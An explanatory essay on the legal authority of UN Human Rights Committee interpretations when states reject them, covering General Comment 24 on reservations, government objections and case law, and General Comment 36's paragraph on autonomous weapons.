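# How much authority expert treaty bodies' interpretations have when states reject them

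## What are expert treaty bodies, and who decides what a treaty means?

An expert treaty body is a committee of independent experts that states set up under a treaty to monitor how they apply it. To do this, the experts have to interpret the treaty, and governments sometimes reply that the interpretation is wrong or that the experts had no power to give it. One such dispute concerns the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (the Covenant), a 1966 UN treaty that protects rights such as life, liberty and free expression. In the *Fifth periodic report submitted by the United States of America* (2021), the U.S. State Department wrote that the government "has not changed its position" that the Covenant creates obligations only towards people who are both inside a party's territory and within its jurisdiction. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, responded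 in its *Concluding observations on the fifth periodic report of the United States* (2023) that it regretted the United States' continued denial that the Covenant applies to people under U.S. jurisdiction but outside U.S. territory.

An expert reading is an expert body's stated interpretation of a treaty provision, in any kind of document. How much authority it has after a party rejects it depends on the powers the parties gave the experts and on who else can say what the treaty means. States would face the same question if they wrote an AI red line (a rule that forbids a specified AI behaviour or use outright) into a treaty and appointed experts to monitor it.

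### The Human Rights Committee

The body in the U.S. dispute is the Human Rights Committee, whose 18 members monitor the Covenant. People often confuse it with the UN Human Rights Council, which consists of governments. The Covenant has 174 parties (Alston 2024).

Articles 28 to 39 of the Covenant set out the rules on membership. Each party may nominate up to two of its own nationals, who must be of "high moral character" and have "recognized competence in the field of human rights". Legal experience is an advantage but not a requirement. The parties then vote by secret ballot at a meeting with a quorum of two thirds of the parties, and a candidate needs an absolute majority of the votes cast. No state may have more than one national on the Committee, and the voters must consider geographical spread and the representation of the principal legal systems.

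Members serve "in their personal capacity", which means they speak for themselves and not for the government that nominated them. Each publicly declares that they will act impartially. A government cannot recall a member whose conclusions it dislikes. A seat falls vacant early only if the member dies or resigns, or if all the other members agree that he or she has stopped doing the job. Governments still have some influence, because terms last four years and only a member's own state can nominate him or her for another. Other UN human rights treaties have similar committees. According to the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), a non-governmental organisation that trains people to use these bodies, they have 10 to 25 members, most on four-year terms, with elections for half the seats every two years.

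The Committee states its expert readings in three kinds of document.

Concluding observations each deal with one country. Every party must report on how it gives effect to the Covenant, first within a year of joining and afterwards whenever the Committee asks. For the latest U.S. review, the Committee sent 29 questions in April 2019, received the report in January 2021, questioned a delegation over two days in October 2023 and adopted its concluding observations at the end of that month. These mostly pair a paragraph of concern with a paragraph on what the state "should" do. The disagreement in this review began when the U.S. State Department objected that several of the questions, on climate change, drinking water, homelessness and access to health care, had nothing to do with the Covenant.

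Views are the Committee's findings on complaints by individuals. The Committee issues them under a separate, optional treaty, the United Nations' *Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966). A person who claims to be the victim of a violation can write to the Committee, which decides whether the state broke the Covenant and, if so, names a remedy. The United States has not joined the Protocol and told the Committee in 2021 that it was not considering doing so. Individuals therefore cannot bring the dispute over territory to the Committee as a complaint against the United States. Complaints by other states follow a separate procedure in the Covenant itself.

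A general comment is a published statement, addressed to all the parties, of how the Committee understands a provision or a problem that runs through the whole Covenant. The Committee set out its position on people outside a state's territory in General Comment 31 of 2004, and in 2023 it referred the United States back to that document.

The Committee's power to issue general comments comes from Article 40(4), under which it "shall study the reports submitted by the States Parties" and "shall transmit its reports, and such general comments as it may consider appropriate" to all of them. Under Article 40(5), the parties "may submit to the Committee observations on any comments that may be made". Neither paragraph obliges a party to accept a comment, or the Committee to answer an observation or revise its text. The word "interpretation" does not appear in Article 40.

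Governments have used the right of reply for serious legal argument. The U.S. government's *Observations on Human Rights Committee General Comment 31* (2008) are 11 pages long. Its *Observations on General Comment No. 24 (52)* came from an earlier and sharper dispute over reservations, which are declarations a state makes when joining a treaty to exclude or change the effect of a provision for itself. Governments also comment on drafts, a stage that Article 40 does not mention, so a party can object both before an interpretation is final and afterwards. In *Observations of the United States of America* (2014), the U.S. government thanked the Committee for the opportunity to respond to the draft of General Comment 35, on liberty and security of person.

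### Who can settle the meaning

Everyone who applies a treaty interprets it. Dörr and Schmalenbach (2012), in the standard commentary *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, observe that no one can apply a rule without some understanding of its scope and content. Pellet, in *Canons of Interpretation under the Vienna Convention*, calls interpretation an unavoidable part of applying the law in any legal order and thinks it matters most in international law. International law has no legislature and no court to which every dispute must go, so the power to settle a treaty's meaning is divided among several actors.

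The parties to a treaty together have the strongest claim to decide what it means, because the treaty is theirs. An interpretation they agree on is called an authentic interpretation. They can reach one in a formal agreement or through the way they all apply the treaty over time.

A court can settle a treaty's meaning for the states before it if they have accepted its jurisdiction. The Covenant has no clause that sends disputes about its meaning to a court, and Article 44 only leaves the parties free to use other procedures they have agreed on. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, has still interpreted the Covenant. In a legal memorandum, the U.S. State Department (2014) acknowledged that the Court (in two opinions), the Committee and a number of close allies had called the U.S. reading of the Covenant's scope into question. Neither opinion came in a case against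 the United States, and the government kept its reading.

Where the parties have not agreed on a treaty's meaning and no court has jurisdiction, each party provisionally interprets the treaty for itself. Its reading guides its own conduct but does not bind the other parties, who can protest and, if they think the reading is a pretext, accuse it of a breach. Each party must also interpret in good faith, so it may not choose a meaning merely because it is convenient.

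The Human Rights Committee fits none of these descriptions. It is not a party to the Covenant, and its members do not represent the parties, so agreement among them is not agreement between states. Under Article 39, twelve members make a quorum and a majority of those present decides. So seven people could in theory adopt an interpretation of a treaty with 174 parties, although the Committee normally seeks consensus before voting.

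The Committee is not a court either. The Covenant's closest equivalent to a lawsuit is the Article 41 procedure, which lets one state complain about another if both have declared that they accept it. Even then, the Committee does not rule on the law. It offers to help the states reach a friendly settlement, and if that fails it issues "a brief statement of the facts" with both sides' arguments attached. If both states consent, it may then appoint a five-member conciliation commission, which can make findings of fact and suggest a settlement. The states have three months to say whether they accept the commission's report. The governments that drafted these articles evidently wanted to keep the final decision for themselves.

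The Committee has claimed more for its work on individual complaints. In General Comment 33, the UN Human Rights Committee (2009) conceded that its function in these cases is "not, as such, that of a judicial body", but added that its views have some of the main characteristics of a judicial decision, including the members' independence and a considered interpretation of the Covenant's language. It also called its views "an authoritative determination by the organ established under the Covenant itself" and said that this organ is charged with interpreting the Covenant. The essay *Giving Meaning and Effect to Human Rights*, on the contributions of the Committee's members, likewise treats authoritative interpretation as the most important one.

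There is a reasonable argument that the Committee can decide what the Covenant requires. The parties created it, elected its members and told them to study every party's record, which makes no sense unless the members can interpret the Covenant. If each government could then substitute its own meaning, the monitoring would come close to self-assessment. Governments that disagree can point out that the drafters let the experts comment and the parties answer, but did not write that the comments are binding. The text favours the governments on that point. It gives much less support to treating a general comment as worthless, since the parties would hardly have told a committee to send them comments they did not have to read.

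### The rules of interpretation

Anyone who interprets a treaty is supposed to follow the method in Articles 31 to 33 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (the Vienna Convention).

Article 31 is the general rule. An interpreter reads the words in good faith, in their ordinary meaning, in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. Context means the rest of the text, including the preamble and annexes, and any agreement that all the parties made when they concluded the treaty. The interpreter must also take account of three things from outside the text:

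- any later agreement between the parties on what the treaty means;
- subsequent practice, which is what the parties do and say in applying the treaty, if it establishes their agreement on the meaning;
- other rules of international law that apply between the parties.

If the parties meant a word in a special sense, that sense prevails.

Article 32 allows interpreters to use supplementary means of interpretation, chiefly the records of the negotiations and the circumstances in which the states concluded the treaty. Interpreters may use these to confirm a meaning already reached under Article 31. They may use them to determine the meaning only where Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or produces a result that is manifestly absurd or unreasonable. Under Article 33, if a treaty exists in several languages, each authentic text is equally authoritative unless the parties have agreed otherwise.

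The dispute over whether the Covenant applies abroad illustrates this method. Under Article 2(1), a party owes the rights "to all individuals within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary Record of the 2379th Meeting* (2006) sets out the U.S. argument. Mr Waxman, for the U.S. delegation, first argued from ordinary meaning that a person must satisfy both conditions because "and" joins them. He then cited the negotiating records, which show that Eleanor Roosevelt, representing the United States, proposed adding the words "within its territory" in 1950. According to Waxman, the purpose was to ensure that states would not have to apply the Covenant abroad. He used the records to confirm his reading of the text, as Article 32 of the Vienna Convention permits.

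The UN Human Rights Committee relies on the same rules. In 2023 it asked the United States to interpret the Covenant by the ordinary meaning of its terms in their context, "including subsequent practice", and in the light of its object and purpose, citing the International Court of Justice and the practice of states in support. The Committee's strongest argument is the treaty's purpose, because a treaty meant to protect people from abuse by governments does so badly if a government can escape it by acting across a border. The United States has its strongest argument in the wording. The Committee has more difficulty relying on practice, because Article 31 requires practice that establishes the parties' agreement, and the United States has said for decades that it does not agree. Two competent lawyers can apply these rules correctly and reach different conclusions, so it matters whose reading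 counts. Articles 31 to 33 give no guidance on that for expert bodies, which they do not mention.

### Four grades of authority

A reading of a treaty may be binding, authentic, persuasive or merely informative.

A state must follow a binding interpretation even if it thinks the interpretation is mistaken. A judgment of the International Court of Justice binds the states in the case. States can also make another body's decisions binding, but they have to say so in a treaty, and they did not do so in the Covenant.

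An authentic reading of a treaty gets its authority from the parties' agreement. It is not binding unless the parties choose to make it so. Article 31 requires interpreters to take the parties' agreement into account together with the context, but the rest of the text still matters. An expert committee cannot produce an authentic reading alone, though the parties can make its reading authentic by agreeing with it.

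A persuasive reading carries weight because of who gave it and how well they reasoned. A court or government may depart from it but ought to explain why. Some persuasive readings count for more than others, and the International Court of Justice may give "great weight", in its words, to an expert body's reading that does not bind it.

An informative interpretation lets others know what its authors think. A government may find it useful, as it might a good law review article, and can set it aside without giving reasons.

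The Committee's own term, "authoritative", does not match any of the four. It suggests that the Committee's interpretations are more than persuasive, but the Covenant gives no basis for calling them binding. The conduct of the United States is also hard to classify. In its 2021 report, the U.S. State Department wrote that it had carefully considered the Committee's views, and over the years U.S. officials have answered the Committee's reading of the Covenant's territorial scope with arguments from text and negotiating history. Governments do not usually do this for a document that is merely informative, but the United States has never accepted that it owes the Committee an explanation.

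## Why did the United States, the United Kingdom and France reject General Comment 24?

The Human Rights Committee adopted General Comment 24, on reservations to the Covenant, on 2 November 1994. Within a year, the United States, the United Kingdom and France had each sent a critical reply under Article 40(5). Most general comments explain what a right requires, but this one addressed how much of the Covenant each state had accepted on joining and who could decide that. It therefore affected the governments' own position as parties more directly than a comment on prisons or fair trials would have.

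### What the Committee claimed

By 1 November 1994, 46 of the Covenant's 127 parties had made 150 reservations in total, according to the Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 24 (52)* (1994). Some excluded a particular right, some used general terms to keep national law above the Covenant, and others limited the Committee's competence. The Covenant does not mention reservations, so the Committee started from the general rules in the Vienna Convention.

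Under Article 19 of that convention, a state may not make a reservation that is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose, meaning its basic aims. Articles 20 and 21 let the other parties accept a reservation or object to it. A party that says nothing for twelve months is treated as accepting it. If a party objects, the treaty normally still applies between it and the reserving state, except for the reserved part. The objecting party can instead declare that the treaty will not be in force between them.

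The Committee thought these rules worked badly for human rights treaties, which give rights to individuals and are "not a web of inter-State exchanges of mutual obligations". If a government reserves the power to censor newspapers, the reservation harms its own journalists, so foreign governments have little reason to object. States had objected to Covenant reservations only occasionally, and their objections were often vague about legal effect. The Committee concluded in paragraph 17 that silence could not safely be treated as approval. Redgwell's *Reservations to Treaties and Human Rights Committee General Comment No. 24(52)* (1997) quotes Rosalyn Higgins, then a member of the Committee, who had described something close to "a collusion to allow penetrating and disturbing reservations to go unchallenged".

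In paragraphs 8 to 11, the Committee described the reservations it considered impermissible. It said a state may not reserve against a peremptory norm, which is a rule such as the ban on torture that no state may contract out of, or against any Covenant provision that represents customary international law, the unwritten law that arises from what states generally do and accept as law. For example, a state could not reserve the right to torture, to detain people arbitrarily, to execute pregnant women or children, or to permit the advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred. The Committee did not rule out every reservation to a right that the Covenant protects even in an emergency, but it put a "heavy onus" on the state to justify one. In paragraph 11, it added that a state could not use a reservation to opt out of reporting or to reject the Committee's competence to interpret the Covenant.

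The dispute centres on paragraphs 16 to 20, especially paragraph 18, where the Committee made two claims. The first was that it "necessarily falls to the Committee to determine" whether a reservation is compatible with the Covenant's object and purpose, because this task is inappropriate for states when human rights are at stake and because the Committee cannot examine a report or a complaint without knowing what the state owes. The second was that an unacceptable reservation "will generally be severable", meaning that the reservation has no effect and the state remains bound by the whole treaty, including the part it tried to exclude.

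The governments objected most strongly to severability. The Committee had argued at some length for its power to decide, but it gave severability only two sentences and cited no authority.

### The objection that the comment is not binding

The U.S. government replied on 28 March 1995, a day before the Committee began to examine its first report. It accepted that the Committee was right to worry about excessively broad reservations, but objected to the sentence in paragraph 11 about reservations that reject the Committee's competence to interpret the Covenant. Read literally, it wrote, the sentence made disagreeing with the Committee contrary to the Covenant's purpose. It argued that the Covenant does not oblige parties to give effect to the Committee's interpretations, and that the drafters could have given the Committee that role "but deliberately chose not to do so". A state therefore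 had no need to make a reservation against a power the Committee lacked. The government also offered a milder reading, in which the Committee meant only that a state cannot use a reservation to avoid reporting.

The British government made the same point more politely at the start of its letter of 21 July 1995. It wrote that general comments are not legally binding but "nevertheless command great respect" because of the Committee's standing and the Covenant's importance.

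The objection that the Committee's comments are not binding is correct, but the Committee never called them binding in General Comment 24, and its opinion on reservations might still be right. To refute that opinion, the governments had to show that the Committee had misread the law.

### The objection that the Committee has no power to decide

France made the sharpest objection in its *Observations of States parties under article 40, paragraph 5, of the Covenant* (1995), which the UN published in the Committee's 1996 annual report. France argued that any treaty body owes its existence exclusively to the treaty and has only the powers the parties gave it. It said that, unless the treaty provides otherwise, it is for the parties "and for them alone" to decide whether a reservation is compatible with the treaty. The U.S. government likewise complained that the Committee appeared to "divest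 States Parties of any role in determining the meaning of the Covenant".

The British argument was more careful, and it is the most useful of the three because it separates two things that paragraph 18 runs together. The United Kingdom agreed that the Committee "must necessarily be able to take a view" of a reservation where its work requires one. It might need a view to decide a complaint, to question a government about its report or to write its conclusions. What the British disputed was the verb "determine". (They cited it as paragraph 20, but it stands in paragraph 18 of the published text.) They gave three reasons, while saying that they did not wish to take a final view:

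- Even if the ordinary law on reservations suited human rights treaties badly, that would not give the Committee a new power. Only an amendment to the Covenant could do so.
- A ruling on a reservation could settle the matter only if it bound every party, and the parties would have had to agree in advance to accept such rulings.
- A court reaches a decision after full legal argument, and a determination made without a judicial process is different in quality.

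The United Kingdom also doubted that the ordinary law on reservations was unsuitable for human rights treaties. The object and purpose test comes from the International Court of Justice's 1951 advisory opinion on reservations to the Genocide Convention, which is a human rights treaty. The Court had recognised that the parties to that convention have only a common interest and no interests of their own, and had designed its approach to reservations with that in mind. The United Kingdom added that states do hold each other to the Covenant, both through diplomacy and through the Article 41 procedure for complaints between states. It also asked why the Committee would leave other parties their normal role when a reservation was clearly compatible but take it away when there was reasonable doubt.

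Other treaties give the governments some support. The UN secretariat's survey *The Practice of Human Rights Treaty Bodies with Respect to Reservations* (2005) notes that under the racial discrimination convention, a reservation counts as incompatible if at least two thirds of the parties object to it. States adopted that convention a year before the Covenant, so the Covenant's drafters had a model for deciding the question collectively, in which the parties made the decision. The survey also reports a legal opinion that the UN's Treaty Section prepared in the 1980s for the committee on discrimination against women. The opinion concluded that the committee's functions "do not appear to include a determination of the incompatibility of reservations", although the committee might have to comment on them.

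These points do not defeat the Committee's best argument. A body that examines whether a state keeps its obligations has to form an opinion on what they are, and they depend partly on the state's reservations. But this argument supports only a working opinion, which the British had already accepted the Committee could form, and not the further claim that the parties are unfit to judge reservations.

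The governments' position also has a weakness, which the British partly admitted. They wrote that a test as general as object and purpose will be uncertain in operation without "an objective method for determining whether the criterion is satisfied". They thought binding third-party procedures could be very important, but the Covenant has none. If only the parties can decide whether a reservation is compatible, and most of them stay silent, an incompatible reservation stays in place. The British expected the parties to object in a real case, and wrote that it would be surprising to find a reservation validly condemned if no party had objected to it. The Committee's complaint was that parties often did not object.

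### The objection that severability defeats consent

All three governments argued from the principle that a treaty binds a state only because the state agreed to it. The U.S. government wrote that its reservations were "integral parts of its consent to be bound" and could not be severed from it. If any of them proved ineffective, it wrote, "the ratification as a whole could thereby be nullified". On this view, a legal fiction cannot bind a state to a provision from which it expressly withholds consent. France called the Committee's sentence on severability incompatible with the law of treaties. The United Kingdom cited the Statute of the International Court of Justice, which refers to rules "expressly recognized by" the states concerned, and thought it hardly feasible to hold a state to an obligation it had expressly refused.

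The three governments agreed much less on what should happen instead. The U.S. government read Articles 20 and 21 of the Vienna Convention as letting the objecting state choose only whether the rest of the treaty applies between it and the reserving state or none of it does. The British questioned whether those articles were meant to cover incompatible reservations, since it makes little sense to let a state accept a reservation the law forbids. They preferred the 1951 opinion, under which a state that makes an incompatible reservation is not a party unless it withdraws the reservation. France reached the same result by reasoning that the reservation is a condition of the state's consent, so if the reservation is invalid, the state has not consented and is not a party.

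The British accepted that "severability of a kind may well offer a solution in appropriate cases", though they wrote that its contours were only beginning to emerge in state practice. In their view, severance would have to remove both the reservation and the parts of the treaty to which it applied. They also predicted that, under the Committee's approach, governments could no longer promise their parliaments that a reservation would hold, so some would decline to ratify human rights treaties and some existing parties might leave.

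France argued that reservations let states reconcile a treaty with their constitutions and so bring in members that would otherwise stay out. The United States similarly argued that one of the Covenant's primary purposes was to secure the widest possible adherence, which called for a fairly liberal approach to reservations. The Committee had acknowledged that reservations could serve a useful function (paragraph 4), but it was concerned about states that reserve so much that they accept "no real international rights or obligations" (paragraph 12).

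### One reservation under four theories

The American reservation on juvenile executions shows how the choice between these theories can affect a prisoner. Article 6(5) of the Covenant forbids death sentences for crimes committed before the age of 18 and forbids the execution of pregnant women. When the United States ratified the Covenant in 1992, it reserved the right, within its constitutional limits, to impose capital punishment on anyone other than a pregnant woman, including for crimes committed under 18. The U.S. Supreme Court had held in *Stanford v. Kentucky* (1989) that the Constitution allowed the death penalty for crimes committed at 16 or 17.

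Suppose that an American state sentences a man to death for a murder he committed at 17.

| Theory | Is the United States a party to the Covenant? | Does the sentence breach Article 6(5)? | Who supported the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reservation is valid | Yes | No | The United States |
| The reservation is invalid and voids the ratification | No | No, because the Covenant does not apply | France and the United Kingdom; the United States warned of it |
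| The reservation is invalid and takes the reserved clause out with it | Yes | No | The United Kingdom, in appropriate cases |
| The reservation is invalid and falls away alone | Yes | Yes | The Human Rights Committee |

The prisoner benefits only under the Committee's theory. If the reservation voids the ratification, he is no better off, and everyone else in the United States loses the Covenant's protection too. The British form of severance removes the reservation together with the clause it concerns, which gives the United States almost exactly what it asked for. Finding the reservation invalid would then have almost no effect. The best argument for the Committee's position is that a rule against incompatible reservations should presumably have some consequence. The argument against it is that this would hold the United States to an obligation it had refused in writing.

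Other governments took seriously the separate question of whether the U.S. reservation on the juvenile death penalty was invalid in the first place. Redgwell lists eleven European states that had objected to U.S. reservations by the end of 1993, more than double the number of objections that all reservations to the Covenant had drawn up to the year before. The U.S. government replied that state practice showed no blanket prohibition on the juvenile death penalty in customary law. Its position was stronger on hate speech, which was also on the Committee's list of customary rules not open to reservation. None of the eleven states objected to the U.S. reservation protecting free expression against Article 20, and Redgwell reports a general consensus that it was legitimate.

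France's conduct fits badly with its argument. In October 1993 it objected to the US reservation on juvenile executions as incompatible with the Covenant's object and purpose, but added that its objection did not prevent the Covenant from entering into force between the two countries. Two years later it told the Committee that when a reservation is incompatible, the "only course open" is to treat the state as not a party. If France had applied that rule in 1993, it would have had no Covenant relations with the United States.

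The Committee took up the U.S. reservation on the juvenile death penalty in the same week that it received the American letter. In the Human Rights Committee's *Summary Record of the 1402nd Meeting* (1995), several members criticised the U.S. approach. Mr Kretzmer thought it amounted to complying with the Covenant as long as no federal or state law had to change. Mr Francis noted that four Supreme Court justices had dissented in *Stanford*. Mr Bhagwati saw the issue as whether it was right for any government to impose the death penalty on a minor, not whether the penalty was constitutional. The U.S. delegation defended the death penalty as a serious and considered democratic choice by the American public. A State Department lawyer whom Redgwell quotes had written that nobody could realistically expect the Covenant to overrule the wishes of a majority of citizens in a majority of states.

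In its findings of 6 April, the Human Rights Committee (1995) declared the reservations to Article 6(5) and Article 7, on torture and cruel treatment, incompatible with the Covenant's object and purpose. It recommended that the United States review its reservations with a view to withdrawing them, and urged the authorities to ensure that courts did not sentence people to death for crimes committed before they were 18. The Committee thus used the power it claimed to judge reservations, but, at least in that document, it did not declare the Article 6(5) reservation severed, which was the consequence it claimed, or find the United States in breach of that article. Because the United States had not accepted the complaints procedure, no prisoner could force the Committee to decide the point. Executions for such crimes ended for a domestic reason in 2005, when the Supreme Court reversed itself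 in *Roper v. Simmons*.

### Precedents from Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights, had applied severability before the Committee did. In *Belilos v. Switzerland* (1988), a woman fined for taking part in an unauthorised demonstration in Lausanne complained that she had not had a proper court hearing. Switzerland relied on a declaration it had made when it ratified the Convention. The Court treated the declaration as a reservation, found it too general to be valid and held Switzerland to the full right to a fair hearing. The Court had no doubt that Switzerland regarded itself as bound by the Convention whether or not the declaration was valid.

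The Court went further in *Loizidou v. Turkey*. Turkey had accepted the Strasbourg complaints system only for events on its own territory, which would have excluded cases from northern Cyprus. On 23 March 1995, five days before the date of the American letter, the Court held that this limit was invalid and that Turkey's acceptance stood without it. It reasoned that Turkey must have known that other parties considered such limits doubtful, and had taken the risk that judges would strike out the limit and leave the acceptance in force.

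These cases supported the Committee on severability. They show that a state can be bound without its reservation and that the treaty system does not collapse, since both countries stayed in. They helped the Committee much less on competence, because the parties to the European Convention had agreed to a court whose judgments bind the states in the case. The British letter cited a 1978 Strasbourg judgment on another point and did not mention *Belilos*, but its distinction between judicial decisions and other determinations is an answer to it. Severance was also easy in *Belilos* because Switzerland wanted to remain a party either way, whereas the United States had told the Committee in writing that its consent depended on its reservations.

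### Kennedy v. Trinidad and Tobago

The Committee applied paragraph 18 to an individual complaint in 1999. Death row prisoners in Trinidad and Tobago had been complaining to international bodies, and the complaints took time. Delay could prevent an execution because the Privy Council in London, the country's final court of appeal, had ruled in a 1993 Jamaican case that executing a prisoner after more than about five years on death row would normally be inhuman. Trinidad therefore left the Optional Protocol and rejoined on 26 August 1998, the day its withdrawal took effect. It rejoined with a reservation that barred the Committee from considering complaints by prisoners under sentence of death about their prosecution, trial, detention or sentence.

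Rawle Kennedy, who was under sentence of death for murder, complained anyway. Trinidad replied that the Committee had exceeded its jurisdiction by registering his case. In November 1999 the Committee, citing General Comment 24, decided that it had the authority to judge the reservation. It held the reservation invalid because the reservation gave one group less protection than the rest of the population. Trinidad remained a party to the Protocol without the benefit of the reservation, and Kennedy's complaint could proceed.

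Four members dissented, among them Kretzmer and Bhagwati, who had both criticised the American reservations in 1995. They argued that a state with no duty to accept the complaints procedure may accept only part of it. They also objected to how the majority applied severability. They thought it reasonable to presume that a state wants to remain a party even if its reservation is invalid, but not when the state has plainly shown the opposite. Trinidad had left the Protocol and rejoined solely to add the reservation. The dissenters concluded that if the reservation was invalid, Trinidad was not a party to the Protocol.

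That reasoning is hard to rebut on the facts, and it is close to what the three governments had written in 1995. Trinidad's next step also supports it. The government withdrew from the Protocol again, this time permanently, effective 27 June 2000. The Committee kept Kennedy's case, which had begun earlier, and in 2002 found several violations, including in the mandatory death sentence. But nobody in Trinidad could bring a new complaint about later events. The British had warned in 1995 that the Committee's approach might lead existing parties to leave, and had noted that a similar point applied to the Protocol. Trinidad could act on its objection because the Protocol, unlike the Covenant, has a withdrawal clause.

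The parties to the Protocol could also object to reservations themselves, as France did in January 2000 to one that Guyana had made on joining. This was consistent with France's position in 1995, when it told the Committee that judging reservations was a matter for the parties. *Kennedy* gave the Committee a precedent for its later cases, but the practical result favoured the state.

### The 2011 Guide to Practice

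The International Law Commission, a body of jurists elected by the UN General Assembly to codify and develop international law, had begun work on reservations before the three governments wrote their letters. Alain Pellet was its rapporteur for this work, and the Commission adopted its *Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* in 2011. The Guide does not bind states, but it is the most thorough attempt to settle the questions that General Comment 24 raised, and it divides them much as the British letter did.

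Under Guideline 3.2, the other parties, dispute settlement bodies and treaty monitoring bodies may each assess, within their own competence, whether a reservation is permissible. A monitoring body may do so to carry out its functions, but its assessment has no greater legal effect than the document that contains it, so if the body can issue only recommendations, its opinion on a reservation is a recommendation. A state must consider the assessment, and the other parties may still judge the reservation for themselves. The Committee was therefore entitled to form a view, but it was wrong to suggest that the parties should not, and France was wrong to claim that only the parties could.

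Guideline 4.5.3 deals with the state that made an invalid reservation. Everything depends on what that state intended:

1. If the state has not said otherwise, and nothing else shows a contrary intention, it counts as a party without the benefit of its reservation.
2. The state may declare at any time that it does not intend to be bound without the reservation.
3. If a treaty monitoring body has expressed the view that the reservation is invalid, the state should make any such declaration within twelve months of that assessment.

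The Guide starts from the Committee's position, since a state that stays silent is bound by the treaty without its reservation. The state can avoid this by declaring that it does not intend to be bound on those terms, which protects the principle of consent that the three governments had defended. An expert body's view has a modest effect. It cannot invalidate the reservation for the parties, but it starts a twelve-month period within which the state should choose between the whole treaty and no treaty. A late declaration may still count, because the Guide uses "should" for the time limit and "at any time" for the right to declare.

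Under these guidelines, the U.S. letter of March 1995 would probably have been enough to rebut the presumption, since it described the reservations as not severable. But if the reservation on juvenile executions was invalid, the United States would then not have been a party to the Covenant, and the U.S. government did not want that either. It wrote only that the ratification "could" be nullified, kept its reservations, and went on reporting to the Committee as a party. The Guide provides no way for a state to be a party on invalid terms, but in practice a state can continue that way for decades if no court rules on the point.

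Treaty bodies had meanwhile taken a less confrontational approach. According to the 2005 United Nations survey, they generally encouraged states to withdraw reservations, even permissible ones, because any reservation reduces the protection a treaty gives. The survey also records that in 1998 the committee on discrimination against women acknowledged the rapporteur's opinion that the permissibility of reservations was primarily a matter for states. A request for withdrawal does not raise the question of who decides whether a reservation is permissible, so a government can refuse it without denying the experts' competence.

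### The American objection after 1995

The U.S. government used its 1995 argument again on a subject other than reservations. The Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No 33* (2008) claimed that the Committee's findings on individual complaints are authoritative. The United States sent observations in response on 23 December 2008, less than two months after the Committee's session ended.

The United States made the argument most plainly in its June 2014 reply to the draft of General Comment 35, on liberty and security of person. It agreed that parties should carefully consider the Committee's views, but wrote that these are "neither primary nor authoritative sources of law". It referred back to its letters on General Comments 33 and 24 for its position on the Committee's functions and authority. It also asked the Committee not to make categorical statements about what states must do without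 grounding them in the Covenant's text or another recognised source of interpretation, as opposed to its own earlier comments.

The dispute over private violence illustrates that request. The Committee's draft said that states must protect people against threats from private individuals and armed groups. The United States replied that the Committee supported this only with its own previous observations and opinions. It contrasted Article 9 with the conventions on racial discrimination and discrimination against women, which expressly require states to act against discrimination by private persons. It added that in 1948 a committee of the UN General Assembly rejected, by 26 votes to 10, a Soviet proposal that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights include a duty to protect people against criminal attacks. It concluded that Article 9 should cover security only in connection with arrest and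 detention.

This objection is better than the claim that the Committee cannot bind anyone, because the Committee can answer it with reasons. Courts also cite their own decisions, but they usually have a mandate to decide. A committee whose authority depends on persuasion gains little by quoting itself to a government that also rejected the earlier statement. There are good arguments for the Committee's reading, chiefly that Article 9 gives everyone a right to "liberty and security of person" and that "security" adds little if it protects only people in custody. The Committee kept its position, writing in the final text of General Comment 35 that the right protects people whether or not they are in detention and obliges states to protect them from foreseeable threats to life or bodily integrity by private actors as well as officials.

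## What did General Comment 36 say about autonomous weapons, and did states accept it?

General Comment 36 is the Human Rights Committee's interpretation of Article 6 of the Covenant, which protects the right to life. The Committee adopted it in autumn 2018, after more than two years of drafting, to replace two short general comments from the 1980s. Most of it covers subjects the Committee knew well, such as the death penalty and killings by police, but paragraph 65 covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without a further human decision. The Committee had no case law on these weapons, and governments were already discussing them in another forum. The Committee claimed much less here than it had in General Comment 24, which the United States, the United Kingdom and France rejected, but some governments still objected that the subject was outside the Committee's remit.

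### What paragraph 65 requires

In General Comment 36, the UN Human Rights Committee wrote that states parties which use, buy, sell, develop or adopt weapons "must always consider their impact on the right to life". As an example, it said that developing autonomous weapon systems "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raises difficult legal and ethical questions, including who is legally responsible for their use. It therefore concluded that such systems "should not be developed and put into operation", in war or in peace, "unless it has been established that their use conforms with article 6" and with "other relevant norms of international law".

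The Committee deliberately wrote "must" for the duty to consider and "should" for the restriction on the weapons. Yuval Shany, the rapporteur who prepared the draft, told his colleagues that if they chose "must" they would have to drop the reference to development, according to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3481st meeting* (2018). Another member, Ms Cleveland, preferred "must" and thought it would cover development by implication, since a state could not use a weapon until it had shown that the weapon was lawful. The Committee kept both "should" and the reference to development. A government that fields such a weapon without meeting the condition therefore goes against the Committee's advice, but the Committee did not clearly say that the government breaks the Covenant. If the weapon then kills someone arbitrarily, the state breaches Article 6 whatever paragraph 65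 requires.

The Committee did not say who must establish that a weapon conforms. The likely model is Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, under which a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use. Shany (2024), in *To Use AI or Not to Use AI*, thinks this procedure influenced the wording. The state carries out the Article 36 review itself and does not have to publish it. If paragraph 65 works the same way, a defence ministry could satisfy it with a memorandum from its own lawyers. The condition still has some value because the state is expected to show in advance that the weapon is lawful. Otherwise, critics would have to prove a violation after someone had died.

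The Committee also did not define autonomous weapons. It described them only as lacking human compassion and judgment, which is true of every machine. Read broadly, that description could cover the HARM missile, which the U.S. Air Force programs to find and attack air-defence systems, and even torpedoes. If it covers only unsupervised systems, a government can reply that its own weapons keep a human "in the loop" to approve each attack, or "on the loop" to stop one. Shany doubts that the distinction between supervised and unsupervised systems will hold, because operators often cannot follow how a system reached its recommendation and tend to trust it anyway.

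At the end of the debate in April 2018, Shany read out a version in which the weapons should not be developed *or* put into operation. The published text has *and* instead of *or*, which could mean that a state may develop the weapons as long as it does not use them. Shany does not read it that way, but a government that reads "and" as strictly as the United States does in Article 2(1) of the Covenant could disagree with him.

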